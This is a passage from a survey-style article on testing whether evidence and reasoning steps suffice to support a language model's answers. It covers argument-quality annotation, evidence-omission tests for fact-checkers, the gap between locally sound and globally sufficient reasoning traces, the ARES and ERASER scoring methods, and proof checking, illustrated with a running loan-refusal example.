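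An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024), had people and models rate sufficiency separately, as low, medium or high. It used 304 arguments from online debates that three experts had rated. The experts' agreement on whether the premises were enough was only 0.27 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The models' ratings were far more consistent. When Google's PaLM 2 was run three times with the experts' guidelines, agreement between the runs was 0.97.

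OpenAI's GPT-3.5 also gave fairly stable ratings, but it systematically disagreed with the experts on sufficiency, even on arguments where all three experts had given the same rating. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues found that adding five PaLM 2 ratings to the experts' ratings raised overall agreement from 0.40 to 0.50, and they recommend models as additional annotators for this reason. But adding only one PaLM 2 rating lowered agreement to 0.37, so much of the gain from adding five probably came from the PaLM 2 runs agreeing with one another. Both models are now old, but pooling several runs of a newer model with human ratings can inflate agreement in the same way.

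Newer models do poorly on a harder task that also depends on judging support. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experts scored each proposal on its overall merit, which depends partly on whether it gives good reasons to expect that its method will answer its question. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the experts' preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so 77% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error on each model's score is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than guessing.

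More capable models are not clearly better at this. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. Almost all the models tested were within two standard deviations of chance, so guessing could plausibly have produced their scores. The comparison with people is not quite even, because the researchers could discuss the proposals and revise their scores, while the models were given the two proposals and had to answer.

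Some judges are too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B correctly classified 100% of the proposals that experts considered highly sound but only 5.4% of those they considered unsound. With a more aggressive prompt, it correctly classified 74.4% of the highly sound proposals and 55.6% of the unsound ones. This judge's verdicts on the same proposals therefore depend partly on the prompt's wording.

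### What a rating means when experts disagree

Experts often disagree about whether premises are enough for a claim. Gurcke and colleagues asked five people whether the premises of 100 essay arguments were sufficient for the students' own conclusions, and agreement among the five was low (alpha = 0.23). No argument received the top rating from a majority of them.

Raters can agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether it is sufficient. Suppose two loan officers both think the three reasons put the risk of default at 50%. One considers only the bank's losses and would refuse any applicant with a risk above one in seven. The other also considers what the applicant loses without a car, and would refuse only above 60%. So only the first rates the reasons sufficient for refusal. A rating from low to high doesn't show why they disagree. They could avoid this by deciding together beforehand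 what the decision is for and how bad each mistake would be.

Other disagreements are about facts or come from mistakes. Baig and colleagues had four researchers score each set of proposals alone, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. The transcripts contain disputes about how well particular techniques would work, and cases where someone had misread a proposal. Estimated agreement was 53% before discussion. It rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues used the revised scores and kept only those the researchers held with strong confidence, and to 77% when they also required the proposals' scores to differ by at least two points on a five-point scale.

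Discussion may improve the judgements, but the other two steps only select the clearer cases. The 77% therefore applies to pairs in which a researcher saw a large difference and felt sure of it. Similarly, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues compared the models with experts on sufficiency only for the 113 arguments, little more than a third of the total, on which the experts were unanimous. Scores on such cases can show that a judge makes obvious mistakes, but they are weak evidence of how well it rates borderline arguments, for which people are most likely to want a second opinion.

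A rating of a borderline argument is best read as a report of how a particular group judged it. "Two of three loan officers found these reasons enough to refuse" is more informative to the bank than the label "sufficient", and it would be reasonable to have a model judge predict that split instead of a single correct answer.

### Deleting evidence to see whether the checker notices

Researchers can also create insufficient evidence by removing part of the evidence that settles a claim. They first used this omission test on automated fact-checkers, which receive a claim and some evidence and answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

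In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) deleted text from the evidence used to check claims. They removed either whole sentences or smaller parts that a sentence can lose and stay grammatical, such as adjectives, numbers, dates and subordinate clauses. For example, one claim says that Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005, while the evidence gives the year as 1935. Without the year, the evidence can no longer refute it. Because some deletions remove nothing important, the researchers asked people whether the remaining text was still enough to judge the claim. They then compared those answers with the verdicts of three fact-checking models of the time. The resulting test set is called SufficientFacts.

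The models detected a missing date 63% of the time but a missing adverbial modifier only 21% of the time. Adverbs often determine how strong a claim is. Another claim in the study is that a writer "heavily revised" a screenplay. Without the word "heavily", the evidence still shows that the writer revised the screenplay, but not how much. The shortened evidence shares most of its words with the claim, and earlier research had found that fact-checking models rely too much on such overlap. Some could reach the right verdict from the claim alone.

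Training on examples with deleted evidence improved the models' F1 by up to 17.8 points on recognising insufficient evidence and by up to 2.6 points on ordinary fact-checking. But the deletions have to be realistic. Otherwise, a checker might learn to spot the kinds of gap that the deletion program makes and still miss the gaps in badly selected evidence.

A modern language model's training data may also include the date uranium-235 was discovered. If the model still answers "refuted" after that date is removed from the supplied text, its verdict is correct but does not come from the evidence it cites. Testers therefore need to tell the model to judge only from the supplied text, or build the test from invented facts.

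Similar failures occur when a model answers questions from documents retrieved by a search. Joren and colleagues labelled the retrieved text as sufficient or insufficient for answering each question. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work, reporting that small models abstained or made mistakes even when the text was sufficient, while large models tended to answer even when it was insufficient. A model that answers too readily is more dangerous for a reader who relies on its reasons, because its under-supported conclusions look like ordinary answers.

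Search results can easily be relevant to a claim without being enough to establish it. Pavlíček and colleagues give the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it takes three facts, each from a separate passage: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is in France. A search that returns only the first two passages has found highly relevant evidence, but not enough to establish the claim. More searching would fix this, but it would not help a checker that already has all three passages and fails to combine them.

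Pavlíček and colleagues tracked the evidence from the search to the verdict to separate these failures. They tested 293 claims with an open model of 9 billion parameters, and at first kept the collection of passages so small that almost any search would succeed. One search delivered the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence should have settled, and in 33 of those cases the judge had received all the evidence.

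The model abstained in 15 of the 33 cases. In the other 18, it gave a verdict that the system's safety rules overturned. One rule accepts "supported" or "refuted" only if the model has marked at least one passage as pointing to the same verdict, with confidence of 0.6 or more. Another accepts "supported" only if the model has marked the evidence as covering the whole claim. These rules are meant to catch under-supported conclusions, but on a set of real-world claims they lowered accuracy by six percentage points, to 65.0%.

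In one case, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence saying that the holiday honours them, marked it as refuting the claim and reasoned that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported that verdict, a rule changed it to "not enough information". The stated reasons did not justify the original verdict, but the correction was also wrong because they fully justified the opposite one.

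Searching matters more when the evidence is hard to find. When the search covered the full collections, which included some 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and more elaborate search methods did not reverse the drop. Among the Wikipedia claims, the drop came from those whose correct label was "not enough information". The model may have been misled by passages that looked relevant but weren't, or the larger collection may have contained evidence that the people who labelled the claims had missed.

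### Asking whether the claim is too strong

A reviewer can also keep the reasons fixed and ask which conclusions they support. The three loan reasons are enough for some conclusions but not others, so changing the conclusion may be easier than finding more reasons.

James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, apply this to scientific papers. They collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers, together with supporting text, figures and tables from the rest of each paper. Eight open models picked out the claims and evidence, then scored each claim for overstatement from 0 (the paper fully supports the claim) to 1 (the claim clearly goes beyond the paper's support). A claim can be true and still get a high score, for instance if the paper tests a method on two datasets and says it works in general.

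The models scored each claim once from the paper alone and again with each of the paper's peer reviews. The reviews made the models slightly more critical. Scores rose in 51.0% of cases and fell in 32.6%, but the average increase was only 0.028. The reviews also brought the models' scores closer together, perhaps because all the models were reading the same criticisms. James and colleagues then trained another model to predict and explain the scores.

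To check these scores, two evaluators with PhD-level knowledge of the field rated only 30 claims, about 0.3% of the collection, from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha between their ratings and the models' scores, grouped into five equal bands, was 0.62. That is much higher than the 0.27 among the experts who rated debate arguments, but claims about a paper's own results may well be easier to judge. All the papers also came from a selected group whose reviewers had given identical overall scores, so the method could do worse on papers that divide reviewers.

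James and colleagues let the models disagree. They keep every individual score for training, reasoning that people can legitimately disagree about degrees of overstatement, and use the average for testing. An average of 0.5 could therefore mean that every model found the claim half-supported, or that half of them found it fine and the others found it badly exaggerated, a difference that would matter to someone revising the paper.

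*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) proposes rewriting a claim until the evidence supports, or "licenses", all of it. Li describes a claim by its hypothesis, strength, boundary (the conditions under which it is supposed to hold) and modal status (such as possible or established). The *claim–evidence gap* is the mismatch between the support the claim requires and the support the evidence provides. An author can close the gap by collecting more evidence or by changing the claim's strength, boundary or modal status.

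To support the claim "this applicant will default", the bank could ask for more evidence, such as recent bank statements. Or it could weaken the claim to "this applicant is riskier than most", narrow it to a loan of the size requested, or change "will" to "may". These changes can produce several acceptable claims, none of them stronger than the others in every respect. For example, "this applicant would probably struggle with a loan this large" is narrower but more definite than "this applicant may struggle with any loan". Li's procedure therefore allows for a set of strongest permitted claims, and the author chooses one.

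Li also wants each claim published with a "non-claim", a stronger statement that the evidence does not establish. If an AI system predicts a molecule's structure, the claim could be that a specified model supports the structure, with a note that this is not experimental proof of what the molecule does. In the loan advice, the claim might be that the applicant's record suggests above-average risk, with a note that it does not show they would fail to repay a smaller loan.

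Li proposes a conceptual framework but does not test whether it makes claims more accurate. Ratings are still needed, because someone has to judge how much support a claim requires and how much the evidence provides. Raters who disagree about whether three reasons are enough will probably also disagree about which claim those reasons justify. A written non-claim at least gives them a specific sentence to argue about. It may also be useful to the bank, which might decide to make a counteroffer after reading the non-claim about smaller loans.

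## Checking a chain of reasoning from evidence to answer

The three reasons for refusing the loan are separate, and a reader weighs them together. In many reasoning traces, each step instead builds on earlier ones, and the last should give the answer. A checker can take these steps one at a time, which looks easier than checking a whole argument, but a trace can pass at every step and still fail to support the answer that follows it.

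Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, give an example from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The question was which film's director was born first, "Please Give" or "Moonstruck". According to the supplied passages, Norman Jewison directed "Moonstruck" and was born in 1926, while Nicole Holofcener directed "Please Give" and was born in 1960. The model correctly stated these four facts and that Jewison was born before Holofcener, but then answered "Please Give".

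The model already had all the evidence it needed and had drawn the right inference, so more evidence would not have helped. The only error was that its answer did not follow from its last step.

### Three links

Chu and colleagues distinguish three links, any of which can break while the other two hold:

- Evidence to step: the supplied evidence or the earlier steps must support every step that makes a claim. A trace that meets this condition is *locally sound*.
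- Question to trace: the trace must address what the question asks, which they call *alignment*.
- Trace to answer: the claims in the trace must establish the submitted answer, which they call *closure*.

A response is *globally sufficient* if it has both alignment and closure. The *local-global gap* consists of responses that are locally sound but not globally sufficient.

Closure is similar to evidential sufficiency. To test either, a checker assumes the stated reasons are true and judges whether they are enough to justify the answer. Chu and colleagues apply closure strictly, so the checker is not allowed to supply a necessary fact that the trace leaves out, even if the passages contain it.

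In the loan example, a trace that carefully shows that the applicant is riskier than average would lack alignment, because the bank asked whether to grant the loan. A trace that argues for lending a smaller sum but ends with "refuse" would lack closure. Closure is easier to judge in the film example, because the dates settle which director is older, while no list of facts about an applicant settles a refusal that way.

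### How often sound steps fail to support the answer

Chu and colleagues started with 1,300 questions from three collections, where answering a question requires combining facts from several passages. Human screeners kept the 866 questions for which the passages supported exactly one answer and that answer matched the official one. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters each answered all 866, giving 2,598 responses.

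Two people then labelled each response independently. They judged the steps and the alignment before seeing the model's answer, and closure before seeing the official answer, so knowing that an answer was right could not make its trace look better. They disagreed on 823 responses, mostly about whether a particular step had support, and a third person settled these disagreements. Before the third person stepped in, Krippendorff's alpha for closure was 0.80, much higher than experts reached on the debate arguments.

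| | Globally sufficient | Globally insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| **Every step has support** | 1,914 | 145 |
| **At least one step lacks support** | 371 | 168 |

Of the 313 globally insufficient responses, 145 (46.3%) were locally sound. They fall into three types:

- In 69 cases (47.6%), the trace established the right answer but the model submitted a different one, as with the films. Chu and colleagues call this *answer decoupling*.
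- In 51 cases (35.2%), the trace answered some other question, which they call *path deviation*.
- In the other 25 (17.2%), the trace addressed the question but stopped short of establishing an answer, which they call *incomplete reasoning*.

The gap occurs in only 5.6% of all responses but accounts for 132 of the 484 wrong answers, more than a quarter. A reader who checked each step of those 132 responses against the passages would have found nothing wrong.

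Chu and colleagues also found 28 correct answers, about 1.3% of all the correct ones, whose traces were insufficient to establish them. In 13 of these, every step had support. The opposite mismatch was more common, with 199 wrong answers that had globally sufficient traces, typically because the answer followed from a premise that the passages did not support.

These rates come from favourable conditions, because the screeners had removed every question with missing or ambiguous evidence. The models were small, though, and ran without the "thinking" mode some of them offer, so stronger models may fail less often or in different ways.

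People leave similar gaps. *LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system that checks students' mathematical proofs by translating them into a formal language, collected 137 proofs. Of these, 56 were fully correct, 57 contained at least one wrong step, and 24 (18%) contained only correct steps but were incomplete.

### Checkers for each link

Most automatic checkers compare a model's claims with the evidence, so they test only the first link. Chu and colleagues tried three of them on the 2,598 responses. RAGAS and VeriScore split a response into statements and report what fraction the evidence supports, while AlignScore uses a smaller trained model to score each step. They also added an alignment judge, which is given only the question and the trace, and a closure judge, which is given the question, the trace and the answer. Neither judge is given the evidence, so neither can use it to fill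 gaps in the trace.

They set each checker's threshold so that it would wrongly flag at most 5% of the 1,914 reliable traces. The table gives the percentage of each kind of failure that the checkers then caught.

| Checker | All 145 gap cases | Path deviation | Incomplete reasoning | Answer decoupling | Traces with an unsupported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 11.0% | 9.8% | 20.0% | 8.7% | 40.8% |
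| VeriScore | 9.7% | 11.8% | 4.0% | 10.1% | 39.5% |
| AlignScore | 6.2% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 10.9% |
| Alignment judge | 42.1% | 66.7% | 60.0% | 17.4% | 51.8% |
| Closure judge | 42.8% | 13.7% | 64.0% | 56.5% | 13.7% |

The film example shows why the fraction of supported statements is a poor test. Five steps agree with the evidence and only the answer conflicts with it. If each step and the answer counted as one statement, the response would score 5/6, or 0.83. The 145 gap cases also averaged 0.83 on RAGAS, while reliable traces averaged 0.92, which is too close for a threshold to separate the two groups well.

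The two new judges do much better, but each misses more than half of the gap cases. The closure judge caught 62 of the 145 and would also have flagged up to 95 reliable traces. It is an entailment model from 2022, so a newer one might do better. The alignment judge's scores are hard to interpret because it flagged more of the traces with unsupported steps than RAGAS did, even though it was not given the evidence. Some of those traces also addressed the wrong question, but too few to explain this result, so the judge was probably responding to something besides alignment.

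### Training models to keep the links intact

Chu and colleagues also developed a training method, E-Closure, that uses small changes to a question or its evidence. In one example, the question is which country a book's author was born in. The passages identify the author as Ada and her birthplace as Paris, France, so the answer is "France". One altered version changes her birthplace to Berlin, Germany. Another keeps the passages the same but changes the question to ask for the city.

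The model learns to write the correct response to all three versions. It also learns to change its preferences when the input changes, once for each link:

- With the original passage, it should find the step about Paris more probable than the step about Berlin, and with the altered passage the reverse.
- When the question asks for a country, it should prefer the trace that leads to the country, and when it asks for a city, the trace that leads to the city.
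- After the trace about Paris, it should prefer the answer "France", and after the trace about Berlin, "Germany".

The strength of each preference is a margin:

Δ = ℓ(matching output | input) − ℓ(other output | input)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) in the output. Training penalises margins below about 0.5, so the model has to make the tokens in the matching output roughly 1.65 times as probable, on average, as those in the other output. Testing both directions matters because a model that always preferred "France" would pass half of the tests on the last link.

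The researchers compared E-Closure with ordinary fine-tuning on correct responses and with a method that applies the same kind of margin to whole responses instead of separate links. The figures below are averages over the three models and three question sets.

| Training | Correct answers | Locally sound and globally sufficient | Local-global gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 70.0% | 5.4% |
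| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.8% | 81.9% | 10.7% |
| Margins on whole responses | 90.5% | 81.2% | 11.6% |
| E-Closure | 92.8% | 89.0% | 6.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved the answers and the steps but nearly doubled the rate of the gap. E-Closure avoided most of that increase, though its rate is still slightly above that of the untrained models. The rate rose partly because only locally sound traces can have the gap, and training made many more traces locally sound. As a share of locally sound traces, the gap fell from 7.2% without training to 6.5% with E-Closure, but rose to 11.6% with ordinary fine-tuning.

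The improvement was uneven, and on MuSiQue, the hardest of the three collections, the gap grew for every model, in one case from 5.5% to 18.6% of responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, both wrote the training examples and judged the results, so the trained models may have learned to write responses that it rates highly. People checked samples of the training data and of the results, and they passed 290 of the 300 sets of training examples they inspected.

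### Scoring steps when earlier ones may be wrong

A step can follow logically from an earlier step that is wrong, and a checker that reads the whole trace may accept the later step because it follows. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with ARES, a method that scores each step using only earlier claims that have themselves passed this check.

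ARES relies on an *entailment model*, which takes some premises and a claim and returns a number between 0 and 1 for the probability that the premises entail the claim. You and colleagues suggest that "Sarah is going for an evening run" might get 0.85 from the premises that Sarah put on running shoes, stretched by the sidewalk and did so at sunset. The method then works as follows:

1. Divide the text into base claims, which come from the question or evidence, and derived claims, which are the model's steps.
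2. Score the first step against the base claims.
3. Decide at random whether to keep that step as a premise, with a probability equal to its score. A step that scores 0.9 stays in about nine runs out of ten.
4. Score the next step against the claims kept so far, make another random choice, and continue to the end of the trace.
5. Repeat the whole run many times and average each step's scores.

The average is the step's *stability score*, τ. It estimates the sum, over every possible set of kept premises, of the step's entailment probability given that set multiplied by the probability of the set:

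τₖ = Σ E(kept premises, step k) × Pr(kept premises)

Suppose a trace has three steps and the evidence gives the first a score of 0.9. Each later step scores 0.9 if the previous step was kept and 0.1 if it was dropped. The stability scores are:

- step 1: 0.90
- step 2: 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.82
- step 3: 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756

A checker that assumed all the earlier steps were true would give every step 0.9 and miss the growing uncertainty in later steps. The probability that the whole three-step chain holds is 0.9³, or 0.729. The third step's stability score is slightly higher because that step is sometimes supported even when an earlier one has failed.

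With more than a few steps there are too many sets of premises to try them all, which is why ARES samples. You and colleagues prove how many runs are enough. For a trace with m steps, every estimated score will be within ε of its exact value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of runs N satisfies

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

For ten steps, an error of at most 0.1 and 90% confidence, this requires 265 runs. Longer traces need few extra runs (300 for twenty steps), but halving the permitted error quadruples the number. Far fewer runs may be enough in practice. Cutting the number from 265 to 17 made almost no difference on two artificial test sets and lowered F1 by 0.02 to 0.05 on two sets of more natural reasoning.

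This guarantee covers only sampling error. If the entailment model gives an invalid step a score of 0.9, more runs will only make the estimate of that wrong score more precise. The method also needs someone to split the trace into claims first, and it cannot detect a mistake in only part of a claim.

You et al. tested ARES on four sets of traces with known errors. The table gives macro F1 with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. "Assuming earlier steps" means the entailment model treated all previous steps as true. The model judge read the whole trace and scored every step at once.

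| Test set | ARES | Assuming earlier steps | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (mathematics) | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.643 |
| DeltaBench (long reasoning traces) | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.381 |
| ClaimTrees (artificial rules) | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.628 |
| CaptainCookRecipes (cooking steps) | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.530 |

ARES has a large advantage on ClaimTrees, which the researchers built to contain errors that spread. They removed a rule that the trace needed, so one step relied on the missing rule and later steps built on its result. In one example, the model judge rejected that step but fully accepted the next one, while ARES rejected both. The F1 score for ARES stayed at 0.89 or above on chains of up to 50 steps.

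On mathematics, the plain model judge did as well as ARES, and with the smaller Qwen3-4B it did better, scoring 0.675 against 0.636. You et al. explain that errors spread less in naturally occurring traces, and that when errors do spread, annotators do not always mark the later steps as wrong. Whether ARES is worth the extra computing therefore depends partly on the user's goal. A model judge may be enough to find the first mistake in a trace, but ARES is better suited to finding how much of the trace remains sound despite the mistake.

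ARES does not test alignment, because it scores the steps without checking whether they address the question. A user could test closure by adding the submitted answer as a final claim, but the evidence would still be among the premises and might fill a gap in the trace.

### Right answers from faulty steps

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) provides 437 traces from ten models, six of them fairly small, in which people labelled each of the 2,044 steps. Some questions require combining facts from several passages, and others come from logic exams. A step is "context-faithful" if the supplied text supports it or it follows validly from that text. Like local soundness, this tests support rather than faithfulness in the usual sense, which the paper calls "process faithfulness".

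Among traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. Two of the researchers' own cases illustrate why this does not mean that half of the traces reached it without adequate support.

In the first example, a model had to name the main airport of the city where a footballer's team was based. The passages did not say where the club was, so the model added that it was in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda Airport. The added fact is true, and a reader who knows Stockholm might find nothing wrong with the reasoning, but the step fails because the model was supposed to use only the passages.

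In the second case, the principle is that selling an item "you know to be defective" as sound is fraud. Wilton sold a bicycle with bad brakes while knowing very little about its condition. The model first wrote, incorrectly, that this fitted the principle. In the next step it wrote that nothing showed Wilton knew about the brakes, and it chose the right answer. A rule that rejects any trace containing a faulty step would reject this one, even though the corrected trace supports its conclusion.

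The 49.5% is also not a general rate, because Pham and colleagues chose traces on which three model judges had disagreed. Chu and colleagues' figures imply that at least 187 (35%) of their 539 traces with an unsupported step reached the right answer. On either figure, a correct answer is weak evidence that every step is supported.

"Overreaching claims" were among the most common errors on the logic questions, making up 34.4% of the total. For example, one passage stated that "almost all advances in genetic research" raise ethical dilemmas, and the model turned this into a claim about every advance. In these errors, a step in the trace concludes more than the evidence supports, and a later step can easily build on it.

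Current models detect faulty steps fairly well. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 81.5 out of 100 for finding them, and Gemma 4 31B, an open model, had 77.5. Both were worse at naming the type of error, scoring 72.1 and 58.5. Gemma's F1 for finding faulty steps was 68.8 when its instructions didn't include a list of error types and their definitions.

Pham and colleagues also used their labels for training. When they rewarded three small models only for correct answers, all three gave better answers, but the average step-faithfulness score fell for two of them, including the smallest, whose score dropped from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for the fraction of supported steps raised the smallest model's score to 74.6 and improved its answers further. But the film trace would have earned that extra reward in full, because all five of its steps had support.

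### Naming what justifies each step

A model judge that calls a step valid may be guessing, so a stricter test requires it to name the premises that justify the step. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) applies this test to proofs made of equations, which a program can check exactly. Each step replaces part of an expression using one or more numbered equations. For instance, if equation 1 is f(x) = g(x), a step may replace f(a) with g(a).

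The researchers gave 24 models 200 such proofs, about half of which they had corrupted, and scored the answers at three levels. The first level requires a model only to judge correctly whether the proof is correct. At the second, a model that accepts a correct proof must also justify every step by stating which part changed, where it was, what replaced it and which equation allowed the change. The third also requires the model to explain the first error in an incorrect proof.

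| Model | Verdict only | Also justifies correct proofs | Also explains errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 93% | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 82% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 74% | 71% |
| o3 | 88% | 69% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 6% | 2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 gave the best verdicts, but its score fell 25 points when it had to justify them. The drop makes the problem look worse than it is, because the most common mistake was giving the wrong position for the part that changed. Models usually identified the equation that applied, which matters more when checking whether a step has support.

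A harder task leaves out the cited equations, and the model must find a set that justifies each step or return an empty list if none does. The empty list would also be useful for ordinary reasoning traces, since a model asked to justify a step may otherwise invent a justification. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) found that small models selecting premises for syllogisms sometimes chose premises they did not need, and sometimes fabricated premises, apparently to make the inference work.

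The strongest models can reconstruct missing justifications when the rest of the proof limits what those justifications could be. In another task, Arkoudas and Batzoglou hid 30% to 90% of the formulas, rule names and cited premises in 300 short logical proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro restored 98% of the proofs to a valid form, GPT-5.2 restored 90%, and GPT-4o restored 5%.

But the models do not apply the rules consistently. GPT-5 several times rejected a step that skipped the removal of a double negation, then accepted a step with the same form in another proof. Models also wrote proofs containing faulty inferences that they rejected when shown those inferences alone. Having a model check its own trace one step at a time could therefore catch some mistakes, but a single verdict on a step is not very reliable. Checking is less reliable still on long proofs. On 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, Claude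 Opus 4.5 gave the right verdict 69% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 82%.

A formal checker avoids this inconsistency and can identify what the model needs to fix. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models wrote formal proofs and revised them using a checker's error messages. Of 159 proofs that reached the required conclusion but contained an invalid step, the models repaired 125. Some of the invalid steps cited premises that did not match the earlier conclusions. Few everyday arguments can be checked this way, because someone would first have to translate them into a formal language without changing their meaning.

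### Whether the model used the steps

Entailment checks compare sentences with other sentences, so they test only whether the stated evidence is enough to support the answer. The skip-step model ignores its own intermediate step, but it could still write a trace in which all three links hold. Testing whether a model relies on its stated steps requires an intervention, such as deleting steps to see whether the answer changes.

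When the final step doesn't support the answer, the mismatch gives a hint about how the model reached it. Qwen3-8B wrote that Jewison was born first and then answered "Please Give", so it had not simply read the answer off its final step. It may still have used the steps and made a mistake when matching the director to the film.

Chu and colleagues tested more directly whether models rely on the trace, using 286 questions held out of E-Closure's training. They left the question and passages unchanged, replaced the trace with one that contradicted the passages, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to two answers. After E-Closure training, the models preferred the answer that matched the trace in every pair, so they followed the trace even when the passages contradicted it. An unsupported step is therefore more likely to affect the answer in a model trained this way, which makes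 it more important to check the steps against the evidence.

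## Removing or isolating the reasons a model cites

To find out what a model relied on, researchers either keep only the reasons it cites, which tests behavioural sufficiency, or remove only those reasons, which tests necessity.

A reason can be removed or isolated only if it corresponds to an identifiable part of the input, such as a sentence in a passage or a field on a form. Explanations in free prose often contain inferences that cannot be deleted from the input, so they need other tests.

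### The ERASER scores

The standard formulas come from ERASER, which DeYoung and colleagues released in 2019 and published in 2020. They apply to classifiers that give a probability to each possible answer:

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

Here x is the full input, r is the cited reasons, and m(…)ⱼ is the probability the model gives to j, the answer it chose for the full input.

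Suppose the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.90 for the full application, 0.84 for the three reasons alone and 0.35 for the application without them. The sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06, and the comprehensiveness score is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. Both are good results, because a *lower* sufficiency score is better. It measures how much probability the answer loses when the model has only the cited reasons, so a score of 0 means those reasons are enough to reproduce the model's confidence. A sufficiency score of 0.8, which is easy to mistake for strong support, means the answer has lost almost all its probability.

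The sufficiency score can also be negative. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, give the example of a film review in which people had marked the words "the greatest family-oriented". A model was more confident that the review was positive when it received only those words, so the rest of the sentence must have lowered its confidence. Kamp and colleagues therefore prefer to interpret the score as the impact of the context. The score also depends heavily on the model. Across their tasks, the average score was generally positive for BERT and negative for ModernBERT, although both models received the same marked words.

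A negative score is a cause for concern about evidential sufficiency, because the keep-only test removes counter-evidence along with everything else the model didn't cite. If the application shows ten years of punctual payments, removing them may raise the model's confidence in refusing the loan. The three cited reasons will then get an excellent score because the test removed facts that a careful loan officer would weigh against them.

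### Scoring one reason at a time

Many commercial models return only text, without a probability for each answer. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, therefore run the model several times and count how often its output changes. They calculate two scores for each reason:

empirical necessity = runs in which the output changes / valid runs, after changing only that reason

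empirical sufficiency = runs in which the output stays the same / valid runs, after keeping that reason and removing the other changeable information

Both scores range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more influence, so this sufficiency score runs in the opposite direction to ERASER's.

To measure whether the late payments were necessary, the bank could change "two late payments" to "none", leave the rest of the application alone and run the model ten times. If the model advises approval in seven of the ten runs, the necessity score is 0.7. To measure whether the late payments were sufficient, the bank would restore them and mark everything else about the applicant as unknown. It would keep the requested loan and the lending policy, because the model needs them to make any decision. If the model advises refusal in four of ten runs, the sufficiency score is 0.4. Together, these scores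 would mean that the refusal usually depends on the late payments, but that they are usually not enough to produce it by themselves.

### Whether models cite their most influential reasons

Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY used these scores to test the reasons models give in two tasks. In the first, a model received one of 100 invented client profiles, each with 18 facts such as age, income and financial goals, and chose one of 13 financial advisors. In the second, it rated the risk of 100 invented prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as an attempt to get around a model's safety rules (a "jailbreak") or a request for illegal advice. In both tasks, the model also ranked the three factors it said had influenced it most.

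Four of what the researchers count as eight models are GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning, so the averages below depend heavily on one model. The other four are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The correlations are Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means the model's order matches the measured order exactly and 0 means the two are unrelated.

| | Choosing an advisor | Rating prompts |
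|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of the stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An uncited factor had higher necessity than the weakest cited one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited factor had higher sufficiency than the weakest cited one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The order in which a model states its reasons contains some information about their influence, but how much varies widely. On prompts, its correlation with necessity was 0.711 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.014 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two measures also often rank the importance of the same three cited factors differently. In the advisor task, their rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model.

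A model can easily fail the comparison behind the 58% omission rate, which sets the best of 15 uncited client facts against the worst of three cited ones. Each score comes from only three runs, so some uncited facts probably scored better by chance. The rates for prompts are lower partly because a prompt had at most four risky passages, which usually left no more than one uncited.

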